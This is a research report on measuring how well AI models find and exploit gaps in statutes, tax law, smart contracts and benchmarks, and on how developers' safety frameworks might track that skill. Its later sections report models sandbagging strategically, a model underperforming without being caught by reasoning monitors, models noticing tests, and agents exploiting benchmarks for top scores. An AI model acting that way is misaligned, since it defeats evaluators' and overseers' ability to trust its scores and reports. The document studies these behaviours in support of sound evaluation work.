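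The closest evidence on ability comes from SocioHack, where the trained model did about as well in invented worlds as in realistic settings. A game-like theme therefore seems to make little difference when a model reads rules in prose. But this doesn't show that skill at exploiting a running game would help a model find gaps in a statute. The CoastRunners agent could try its exploit thousands of times and see the score, and BenchJack could rerun a benchmark after each failed exploit. A model used by a tax adviser would have to judge a plan without that feedback, and the models in the tax experiments did this badly.

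## What the cases share and where they differ

In all the cases so far, researchers asked models for roughly the same thing, a result that the rules allow but their makers did not want. The tests differ in what the model received, what it had to produce and who decided whether it had succeeded. The table gives the best result for each kind of test. Dates marked "model of" refer to the model, and other dates refer to the study's publication.

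| Study | Rule system | What the model had to do | How researchers checked the answer | Best result and date | Part of the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadler and Sherburn | Statutes that lawyers had altered | Find and explain the planted flaw | A model judge compared it with the lawyer's explanation | 10% of attempts (model of May 2025) | Spotting |
| Ringe and Folkerts | German regulations as written | Find provisions without a properly cited legal basis | Their own legal analysis | Three published examples, no success rate (October 2026) | Spotting |
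| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | American tax law | Invent a strategy from the law supplied | A tax expert graded it | 11 of 36 got full marks (model of September 2024) | Spotting |
| Blair-Stanek and colleagues | American tax law | Reject strategies with a sabotaged step | They knew that every strategy failed | 24 of 36 rejected as not viable (model of April 2025) | Checking |
| Liu and colleagues | Regulations before later amendments | Earn points under the old rules | A model judge matched plans with amendments | 61% of amendments (model of 2025) | Spotting |
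| Cheng and colleagues | The part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | Turn a flaw into full control | A program tested for control | 21 of 41 flaws (model of April 2026) | Carrying out |
| Cheng and colleagues | Smart contracts | Find the flaw and take the money | They ran the attack on a copy | 12 of 12 contracts (model of April 2026) | All three |
| Wang and colleagues | AI benchmarks | Get a top score without solving the tasks | They ran the exploit | 10 of 10 benchmarks (2026) | All three |
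| Maniar and Banatt | An unpublished role-playing game | Play quests and report defects | A model judge read the game's code | 31 of 48 planted defects (2026) | Spotting |

The tests had models carry out an exploit only where a computer could run the attempt on a copy of the system. In the legal tests, models only wrote an answer.

Models may be much better at exploiting software than law, as the table suggests, but their release dates alone could explain much of the difference. The software results come from one of the strongest models of April 2026, while the results on statutes and tax come from models of 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues used a small open model, and Ringe and Folkerts did not name theirs. Nobody has published a success rate on legal gaps for a leading model released in 2026.

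### Why the percentages cannot be averaged

The percentages measure different things. Sadler and Sherburn's 10% is a share of single attempts. In the smart contract test, a model got credit if any of eight attempts succeeded, and Liu and colleagues counted an amendment as found if any of the model's plans matched it. A model that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in eight about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9^8), so the same ability could be reported as 10% or 57%. Repeated attempts at one problem are not independent, so the true increase would be smaller, but calculating it requires the individual results.

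The evaluators also decided how hard their tests would be. Sadler and Sherburn's lawyers tried to make each flaw hard to see. The smart contract test used only contracts that attackers had already robbed, so each was known to be exploitable. If Sadler and Sherburn added nine easy puzzles that their best model solved 90% of the time, the same model's score would rise from 10% to 50%.

Even on a single test, equal differences in score may not reflect equal differences in ability. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two people who score six and four out of ten on a mathematics test. The first person is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics.

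An average over the table would mostly reflect the choice of tests. Comparing two models on the same test under the same conditions is safer. Researchers can also put several tests on a common scale if the same models take all of them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for a public leaderboard by measuring how far each model scored above or below the average on each benchmark. That scale shows only how a model compares with other models, so a tax agency could not use it to estimate how many loopholes a model would miss.

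### How a court can reject a correct reading

A program in the same state gives the same result every time, whatever its author intended, but a legal gap works only if the officials and courts who apply the rule accept it. They have two main ways to reject it.

One is *purposive interpretation*, reading the words of a rule in light of what the rule is for. The other is a *general anti-avoidance rule*, which lets a tax authority cancel a tax benefit even though the specific rules allow it. The town library could adopt a similar rule that nobody may use the lending rules to keep a book from other readers. Ben's plan would then fail, even though the lending rules allow each return and each new loan. But lending software would keep issuing him the novel until somebody rewrote the code.

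The Canadian case *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) shows how this works. A company can usually deduct past losses from later profits. But if someone acquires control of the company, it can deduct its old business losses only from the profits of the same or a similar business. Courts had long taken "control" to mean holding enough votes to elect the board.

A drug research company had about $90 million of unused losses and other deductions, but too little income to use them. In 2008 it made an agreement with Matco, an investment firm. The company moved its old business elsewhere, and Matco gained a large financial stake and considerable influence over what the company did next, but never a majority of the votes. The company then raised $100 million from new shareholders, invested it in corporate debt, and deducted the old losses from the resulting income.

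On the established meaning of the word, control had not changed hands. Canada's general anti-avoidance rule nevertheless applies if three conditions hold:

1. The taxpayer received a tax benefit.
2. The benefit came from a transaction without a mainly non-tax purpose.
3. The result defeats the purpose of the provisions that the taxpayer relied on.

The Supreme Court had to decide whether the third condition held, and seven of the eight judges found that it did, so the company lost its deductions. The majority reasoned that the restriction existed to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses against income from a different business, and that Matco had obtained the equivalent of control by contract.

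If the judges had only been able to use purposive interpretation, they would have had to stretch the word "control" to cover Matco's contract. Instead, they kept the word's established meaning and applied the anti-avoidance rule, so the plan failed even though the company had read the restriction correctly.

This is a serious problem for anyone writing an answer key. If a model had proposed the plan after reading only the provisions on losses, an expert grading it against those provisions would probably have given it full marks. In Blair-Stanek and colleagues' terms, the plan was viable but not correct. The Tax Court ruled for the company in 2019, but an appeal court ruled against it in 2021, so an evaluator following the latest ruling would have had to change the grade. The final answer came about 15 years after the agreement.

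The risk that a judge will look to the law's purpose and reject a strategy probably varies with the kind of strategy. Blair-Stanek and colleagues class 21 of their 36 past strategies as "legal cleverness", in which taxpayers use the wording of the law to escape a tax entirely. The other 15 delay a tax or shift income to someone who pays less. The risk is presumably greater for a plan that depends on wording than for one that only delays a payment.

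Judges do not always close the gaps that rule makers leave, as the American case *Summa Holdings* showed. General anti-avoidance rules mostly cover tax, and in criminal law courts often resolve real doubt about the wording in the defendant's favor. Interpreting a rule by its purpose can even help the person who found the gap. Germany's citation requirement exists to keep the government within its powers, so a court guided by that purpose might enforce it strictly and declare the uncited provisions void.

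Ringe and Folkerts argue that the law has been protected from exploits because courts absorb most of them and people rarely discover them. They expect AI to make discovery more common. If it does, courts could struggle to absorb the exploits, because a tax authority has to notice each plan and then win in court. It took three courts to settle the one plan in *Deans Knight*. But a court can cancel a tax benefit years after the taxpayer claimed it, which gives taxpayers a reason for caution that smart contract attackers lack.

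### Whether one skill lies behind the results

Suppose a new model is unusually good at exploiting smart contracts. A tax agency should expect it to be unusually good at finding tax loopholes too only if the two tasks draw on the same skill.

Most of the tasks require a model to read a long text closely, work out how distant parts interact and imagine what somebody could do with the combination. Ordinary programming and legal work also require these skills. The skill most specific to finding loopholes is inferring what the rule makers wanted and noticing that the words allow something else. Inventing a tax strategy requires this, but finding a missing citation or taking control of a browser hardly does, because the standard is already clear. So the tasks may share little more than a need for general reasoning ability.

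Two kinds of evidence could show that finding gaps in different domains draws on a shared skill beyond general ability. The first is if models' scores on different gap-finding tests rise and fall together, even after researchers account for general ability. The second is if training a model on gaps in one domain improves its results in another.

For the first kind, researchers can use a partial correlation. Let T be a model's score on tax loopholes, S its score on software exploits and G its general ability, and let r be the correlation between two of these across many models. The correlation between T and S that remains after accounting for G is

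(r(T,S) − r(T,G) × r(S,G)) / √((1 − r(T,G)²) × (1 − r(S,G)²)).

If two gap-finding tests, T and S, have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.85 with general ability, their correlation after controlling for general ability is only 0.28. If their correlations with general ability are 0.90 instead, it is −0.05. A high correlation between the tests could therefore show almost nothing beyond general ability, and the adjusted figure depends heavily on how well researchers measure general ability.

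### How much of a benchmark score is general ability

On ordinary benchmarks, general ability accounts for most of the differences between models. Factor analysis, a method from intelligence testing, looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain the correlations among many scores. Zhu analyzed 96 model configurations (each is one model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks of an Artificial Analysis leaderboard. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the total variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. That study also used Artificial Analysis data, so it does not independently confirm Zhu's result.

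Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A benchmark's subject therefore affects how models rank on it, but not by much.

Part of this pattern comes from differences in the models' age and size. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the main factor's share fell to 59.6%, but this drop is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) adjusted for model size instead. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

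The general factor may also be weakening as models specialize. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that one component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contains just four models, far too few to establish a trend.

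Other researchers have found smaller factors besides the main one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, place models on a single scale that predicts benchmark scores well, but caution that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline component, which distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks but weak at vision and mathematics. The number of factors depends on the method. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight.

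Zhu mainly asked whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use measure something distinct. They did not form a factor of their own. But when Zhu predicted each one from the other benchmarks, three factors explained about 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for a single average score. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods. With other methods that fit less well, the average score did better. Gap-finding might also have a real but small component beyond general ability.

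### What nobody has tested for gap-finding

None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks measures gap-finding, and nobody seems to have done such an analysis on tests of legal, financial and software gaps. The existing studies don't provide enough data for one, because too few models took the same tests. Only o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 took both the test with flaws planted in statutes and the tax test with sabotaged strategies. Claude came last of the three in both, but two random rankings of three models would agree on last place a third of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a common skill.

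A proper study would need many more models. Controlling for one measure of general ability, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero with 20 models, but only about 0.20 with 96. These figures treat the models as independent. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so a study would need more models than the figures suggest. Sadler and Sherburn suggest combining their test with other safety evaluations, which would be a natural way to collect paired scores.

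Zhu proposes two checks for a new benchmark. The first is whether it separates from the general factor after adjusting for release date. The second is whether several factors drawn from the other benchmarks predict it better than their average does. Zhu adds that a benchmark for an ability the others do not cover also needs an outside standard. For gap-finding, that could be the number of previously unknown gaps in real rules that independent experts confirm.

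The evidence from training is also limited. Liu and colleagues found that training on historical regulations helped a model find loopholes planted in invented ones. But all the settings had the same format, with rules in prose, a points list and the same model as judge, so we can't infer much about whether training on software would help with tax.

Moonshot trained one version of Kimi K3.1 Pro with security material and one without, so it may already have the models for a better experiment. Researchers could give both versions the tax and statute tests. If the version with security training also found more legal gaps, while the two did equally well on ordinary reasoning and legal work, that would be good evidence of a shared skill. But the existing tests are probably too small to detect such a difference. With 36 tax strategies from each version and a success rate of around 30%, the difference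 in success rates would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points.

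## What elicitation a trustworthy measurement needs

Testing more strategies would narrow these margins of error, but it would not show whether a model had used its full ability. If an evaluator asks a model for gaps in the town library's two rules and it reports none, it may be unable to find Ben's trick. It may also have misread a vague prompt as a question about spelling mistakes, or needed to look up how the library handles returned books. It may have refused to help anyone cheat, or found the trick and withheld it. The score is zero in every case, so it is evidence of low ability only if the evaluator has ruled out the other explanations.

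In its guidelines, METR (2024), a research group that tests AI agents, sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. A *spurious* failure has an easy fix and reveals little about ability. Examples include a refusal, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and an answer the model submits unchecked with most of its budget left. METR advises evaluators to fix such failures and rerun the task, or to count the run as a success. A *real* failure, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept, has no obvious fix. METR advises evaluators to try to reduce real failures on a set of practice tasks, then leave any that remain in the final test uncorrected. It calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", since it had not yet tried the whole procedure.

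Legal tests have barely enough tasks to set some aside for practice. If Sadler and Sherburn had set aside three of their nine puzzles, each of the other six would have been worth 17 percentage points of the score.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* has the same aim. It asks researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, guard against leaked test data and report methods that failed as well as those that worked. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

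### What each method rules out

*Examples in the prompt* help rule out a misunderstanding of the task. A solved puzzle shows a model how serious a flaw has to be and how much explanation the grader expects. Little evidence isolates how much examples help in law. In the Prolog experiments on tax, similar cases and hand-translated rules together raised GPT-5's score from 53 to 86 out of 100, but the examples may account for only a small part of the gain.

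*Search and tools* rule out a lack of information as the reason a model fails. On Legal Research Bench, tools raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 8.7% to 42.9%. The legal puzzles allowed no search, so their results apply only to models working from the supplied text alone, as a lawyer would rarely do.

*Agent software*, or a scaffold, helps rule out that the model failed because it lost track of a long task. Estimates of its effect differ widely. In the re-evaluation of EVMbench, switching to an open-source scaffold added at most 5 points. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives an illustrative figure from public coding scores, in which a model with a weaker scaffold keeps only 53% of its performance. However, that comparison also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scaffold cannot explain all of the loss.

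A scaffold helps little if the evaluator stops the model early. Evaluators usually set the budget for an attempt in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. The average attempt at the higher limit cost around $10. AISI also found gains of up to 59% on simulated network attacks when it raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Raising the budget requires no technical skill from the user.

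AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on the model's capability. When the budget was raised from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the longest hacking tasks that the strongest models could reliably complete went from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

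Legal tests may show smaller gains from extra compute. AISI found that it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. A model looking for tax loopholes gets about as little feedback as one giving medical advice. But nobody seems to have published how scores on finding legal gaps change with compute, so this is a guess, which a few hundred dollars of testing could check.

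*Further training* helps rule out unfamiliarity with the task as the cause of a low score, and it can undo some kinds of deliberate underperformance. In SocioHack, training raised recall of historical loopholes by 7.5 points. Training can teach a model something new as well as reveal what it could already do. This distinction hardly matters for a model with public weights, because anyone who wants to misuse it can train it too.

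*Versions without refusal training* rule out refusals as the cause of a low score. Developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to turn down harmful requests. For example, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own. This is much better evidence of inability than a low score from the public version, which might have refused.

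Outside evaluators usually get only a model's public version, which can differ greatly from the version given to trusted partners. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as Claude Mythos 5 for a few trusted partners and as Claude Fable 5 for everyone else, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on graduate-level science questions in a Vals AI test when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked questions, and 55.56% when each blocked question counted as a failure. Neither figure measures what the underlying model can do. In some setups, only a separate log showed that the older model had answered.

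In some tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI instead counts refusals as successes to get what it calls a conservative upper bound, according to a passage of its system card quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. The commentator who quotes it suspects that this rule caused the few large jumps in GPT-6 Astra's scores on these tests.

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions about gaps, and it gets 10 right, gets 60 wrong and refuses 30. Its score is 10% if refusals count as failures, 14% if the evaluator leaves them out and 40% if they count as successes. A report that gives all three figures shows readers how much the refusals affect the score. If the range is this wide, the evaluator needs a version of the model that does not refuse. Rewording the request may also help, since the model in SocioHack refused openly worded requests far more often than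 requests to earn points.

### Ten attempts at a puzzle

A model that solves a puzzle on 10% of independent attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10).

Four of the nine legal puzzles were never solved by any model. Unless a model solves at least one of those four, its score cannot exceed 5 out of 9, or 56%, however many attempts it gets. The results therefore don't show that ten attempts per puzzle would raise the best score from 10% to 65%.

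Ten attempts would not quite reach that ceiling either. An average of 10% over nine puzzles, with four at zero, means an average of 18% on the other five. If each of the five had exactly that success rate, ten attempts would solve

5/9 × (1 − 0.82^10) ≈ 48%

of the puzzles. Less even success rates would lower the figure further.

The ceiling is uncertain. Together, the six models made 120 attempts at each puzzle. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a puzzle with a 2.5% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of going unsolved. Another hundred attempts would probably solve it (1 − 0.975^100 ≈ 92%). So the zeros rule out an average success rate much above 2.5% for these models, but a user willing to make many attempts could still benefit from a lower rate.

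*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* reports repeated attempts on real regulations in SocioHack. The untrained model's first recorded strategy for each rule system matched 34% of the later amendments on average. The first ten strategies matched 52%, and the full set matched 54%. If each strategy had an independent 34% chance of matching any given amendment, ten would have matched 98%. The model evidently kept returning to the same ideas, and it found most of what it could by simple repetition early on.

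Repeated attempts are useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks and counted a question as solved if any answer was correct. Average gains ranged from 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

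Even the smaller gain overstates the models' ability, because a user without an answer key would have to choose one of the answers. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical benchmark, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Running a software exploit shows whether it works, but someone with fifty proposed tax strategies has no such test. Software searches can also be laborious if nobody automates the checking. Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs* describes how Sean Heelan used o3 in 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. The model had no tools to test its own reports.

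Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This can be calculated for the legal puzzles because Sadler and Sherburn list what they spent on each model. o3 cost $24 and succeeded on 6 attempts, or $4 per success. Claude Opus 4 cost $93 and succeeded on 2, or about $46 per success.

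These figures leave out the cost of having a lawyer check the answers. Only one in 15 of o3's answers was right. If a lawyer who charged $300 an hour needed 20 minutes to judge each answer, finding a correct one would take five hours on average and cost $1,500, several hundred times as much as running the model. A cheaper model would barely reduce that total, but one that was right more often would. For legal gaps, then, a report should give two figures. For users who can check answers cheaply, it should give the share of problems solved by any attempt. For users who can't, it should give the share solved by the one answer that the model, or a person without the answer key, would choose.

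### Sandbagging and models that notice tests

*Sandbagging* means deliberately scoring below one's real ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect it. One team prepared five models, two of which it had secretly trained to underperform on certain tests, and a second team had to identify those two. After 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and readings of the models' internal activity, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

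Its attempts to recover the hidden ability went better. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the same kind of test restored its full performance. Prompting did not do this reliably, and training against refusals or on other kinds of tests did not work. This single-answer training also improved some honest models, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. That is a problem for catching dishonest models, but much less of one for measuring what a model can do.

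An evaluator of legal gaps could try this by training the model on one solved puzzle and testing it on the rest, if the model's developer allowed it. The method might not transfer, though. Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers and built both sandbagging models from the same base model. They also warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons may be harder to correct.

The evidence that models sandbag without such training is mixed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception before release, found in *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* that GPT-5 sandbagged in some scenarios to avoid having capabilities removed. *Scheming research*, a list of its findings, records strategic underperformance in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 but low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These tests use constructed situations, so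 they show that models sometimes sandbag when given a reason, but not how often they do it in an ordinary test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, a newer model, could underperform on purpose without being detected by monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that this finding comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Even so, evaluators can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a model tried its best.

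Models also increasingly notice that they are being tested. In May 2026 Apollo Research found that Meta's Muse Spark noticed this at the highest rate Apollo had yet seen in any model. In February Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* cites the model's awareness of being tested as one reason. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being in a test much more often than earlier models, but that this has had only modest effects on its behavior so far.

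A model's ability to recognize a test matters more when the test measures willingness than when it measures ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model may act more cooperatively when it recognizes a test of its conduct than it would in real use. This could partly account for the low cheating rates of some models in games and graded tasks. A model that recognizes a legal puzzle as a test still has to find the flaw, and it might search harder if it guesses that somebody planted one. It could spoil the result only by holding back, which has the same remedy as any other sandbagging.

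METR suggests that evaluators test their elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, a model trained to hide a known ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure does not recover that ability, a low score from another model deserves little trust.

### What a report should state

Many published evaluations leave out basic facts. Gringras and Salahshoor audited thousands of papers that test language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether the reasoning mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for authors.

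A report on a gap-finding test should cover at least the items in this table, which shows how the main legal and tax studies handled each one.

| Item | Legal puzzles (Sadler and Sherburn) | Tax strategies (Blair-Stanek and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Exact dated versions | Named models |
| Tools | No search | Extracts from the law in the prompt |
| Budget | Dollar cost for each model | A single answer per prompt in the generation test |
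| Attempts | 10 or 30 per puzzle | One strategy per prompt |
| Human baseline | None | Experts graded the answers |
| Grader agreement | 25 of 25 answers | Correlation of 0.89 on missing steps, for an earlier grader |
| Error bars by item | 95% intervals, with only nine puzzles | Counts out of 36 strategies |
| Contamination checks | Acknowledged the risk and ruled out search | Searched for precedents of the apparently new strategy |

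The legal study does fairly well on this list, and its main omission is a human baseline. In the tax study, experts graded the models' strategies, but those grades don't show how many good strategies a tax lawyer would write from the same prompt. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 11 successes out of 36 is a poor result or an impressive one.

Error bars need to treat each puzzle or strategy, rather than each attempt, as the unit. Grader agreement needs an adjustment for luck. If 24 of 25 answers are wrong, a judge that rejects everything agrees with the lawyers 96% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

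(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The judge in SocioHack agreed with people on 93 of 100 pairs. The judge had called half of the pairs matches, so chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.93 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.86. The judge for the legal puzzles had a perfect score on a measure that requires at least one correct answer among the 25, so it did not reject everything. Counting how many of the 25 were correct would show how hard the check was.

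METR would also have evaluators describe why the model failed in each unsuccessful run and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. A second team could then try to beat the score. This would be a good rule for gap-finding, since a low score is far more trustworthy after a serious attempt to raise it has failed than when nobody has tried. Evaluators can also commit to their methods before they see any results, so that they cannot pick the most convenient scoring rule afterwards. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting evaluations in this way.

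### Secret questions and outside checks

Publishing test questions lets outsiders check them for mistakes, but the answers can then end up in future training data. Auditors could dispute four of the flaws listed in EVMbench only because they could read the code. Outsiders can't check Gray Swan's private cheating scenarios or most of the questions in Legal Research Bench in this way.

Gap-finding makes the conflict worse, because an answer key may contain instructions for a harmful exploit. The tax team compromised by publishing five strategies and sharing the rest under signed agreements. Planted flaws avoid this problem, because a flaw that exists only in an altered statute can't be exploited under the real one.

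Even a careful evaluator has difficulty keeping questions secret, because running the test means sending them to the model's developer. Anthropic required all users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize, which runs abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified tests on the model under that condition. A law firm or tax agency with a list of loopholes that are still open would have even more reason to decline.

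METR's guidelines recommend collecting specific evidence of contamination, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before excluding a task on which a model did suspiciously well. Otherwise an evaluator could dismiss every surprising success as memorization and report a reassuringly low score.

Outsiders can check a measurement without its full publication. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts of the final test and confirm that the evaluators handled failures properly. For gap-finding, a few independent lawyers could do this in confidence and check the answer key too. Evaluators could also release old questions each year and replace them with new ones. Outsiders could then judge how good last year's test was, while this year's questions stayed out of the training data. The natural time to release a question about a real loophole is after the legislature or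 regulator has closed it, when the answer can no longer do much harm. Replacing questions each year would require a steady supply of new ones, each of which takes hours of a lawyer's time.

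## Whether developers and regulators should track this skill

AI developers publish safety frameworks that say which dangerous skills they will measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. Most frameworks name levels at which a skill would pose a severe risk, and the developer promises new safeguards if a model reaches them. A skill treated this way is called a *tracked capability*. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both track hacking, but no major developer appears to track the ability to find gaps in law or financial regulation.

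### What developers track now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI measures these skills before it releases a new frontier model. A model that reaches the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI also studies Research Categories, such as sandbagging and long-range autonomy, which it has not yet made Tracked Categories.

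The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Finding software flaws comes under cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, which was then unreleased. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test on which Claude Mythos Preview had taken full control in 21 of 41 cases in April.

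These findings led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, to offer Astra's most advanced hacking skills only to a small group of testers at first, and to expand its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but the April 2025 version still seems to be the latest one published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, two weeks before OpenAI gave Astra the Critical label. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes a further document from November, which requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another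 before release. After release, OpenAI looks for misbehavior by the models and for users who misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons or copy them illicitly. That list does not include tax schemes or other legal exploits.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined domain of AI research and misalignment. The April version added a lower tier, "Tracked Capability Levels", for risks that are significant but less than severe. The tier so far applies only to weapons of mass destruction and to AI research and misalignment, but Google DeepMind may extend it. Such a tier would suit gap-finding better than OpenAI's threshold, because exploiting most gaps does limited harm.

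Anthropic's framework has changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The longest part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, covers published Risk Reports and their external review. These reports could discuss gap-finding even without an agreed threshold for it.

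### How a new risk gets onto the list

OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns something significant, and a group of company leaders can recommend changes. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI used to treat unknown risks as their own category and now waits until somebody identifies them. This matters for gap-finding because a company that does not measure a skill is unlikely to learn anything significant about it.

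Companies can revise their frameworks fairly quickly, and Google DeepMind has published four versions in 23 months. Changing a law takes longer, but California, New York and the European Union have all based AI rules partly on these frameworks, according to GovAI. If developers adopt a category now, tracking it could later become a legal duty.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, so it shows what the law already requires. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The risks it addresses include contributing to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. That threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, but it would probably still exclude a loophole that thousands of taxpayers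 use separately over several years.

The European code leaves some room for additions. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the code's safety chapter, that includes steps for identifying risks and setting risk levels. A developer could presumably add gap-finding when identifying risks, without waiting for an amendment to the code.

Persuasion is a useful precedent. OpenAI dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the criteria and that many of its problems need society-wide solutions. According to the LessWrong essay, OpenAI was treating the danger as "mundane and reversible", and it may not stay so. Manipulation nevertheless appears in OpenAI's later framework, presumably because the European code requires it. Loopholes resemble persuasion because the harm is spread out and the remedies lie mostly with public institutions. If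 a company declines to track loophole-finding for that reason, regulators can still require the company to track it.

### OpenAI's five criteria applied to law, finance and software

OpenAI tracks a skill only if the risk meets all five criteria in this table. It has judged that hacking meets them. The ratings for law and finance are rough estimates.

| Criterion | What it requires | Law, including tax | Finance | Software |
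|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A path from the skill to severe harm | Weak | Yes, for banking rules | Yes |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Not yet | Only for smart contracts | Yes |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Doubtful | Possible for banking rules | Yes |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably | Probably | Yes |
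| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or cannot repair | Rarely | Yes for smart contracts, less clear for banking rules | Often |

It is easy to see how legal loopholes reduce tax revenue, but much harder to see how they would kill thousands of people. Somebody would have to find a flaw that disabled, say, a safety regulator, and the deaths would have to occur before anyone restored its powers. This is possible, but Sadler and Sherburn's main example of a legal zero-day, the Australian citizenship crisis, had no such effect.

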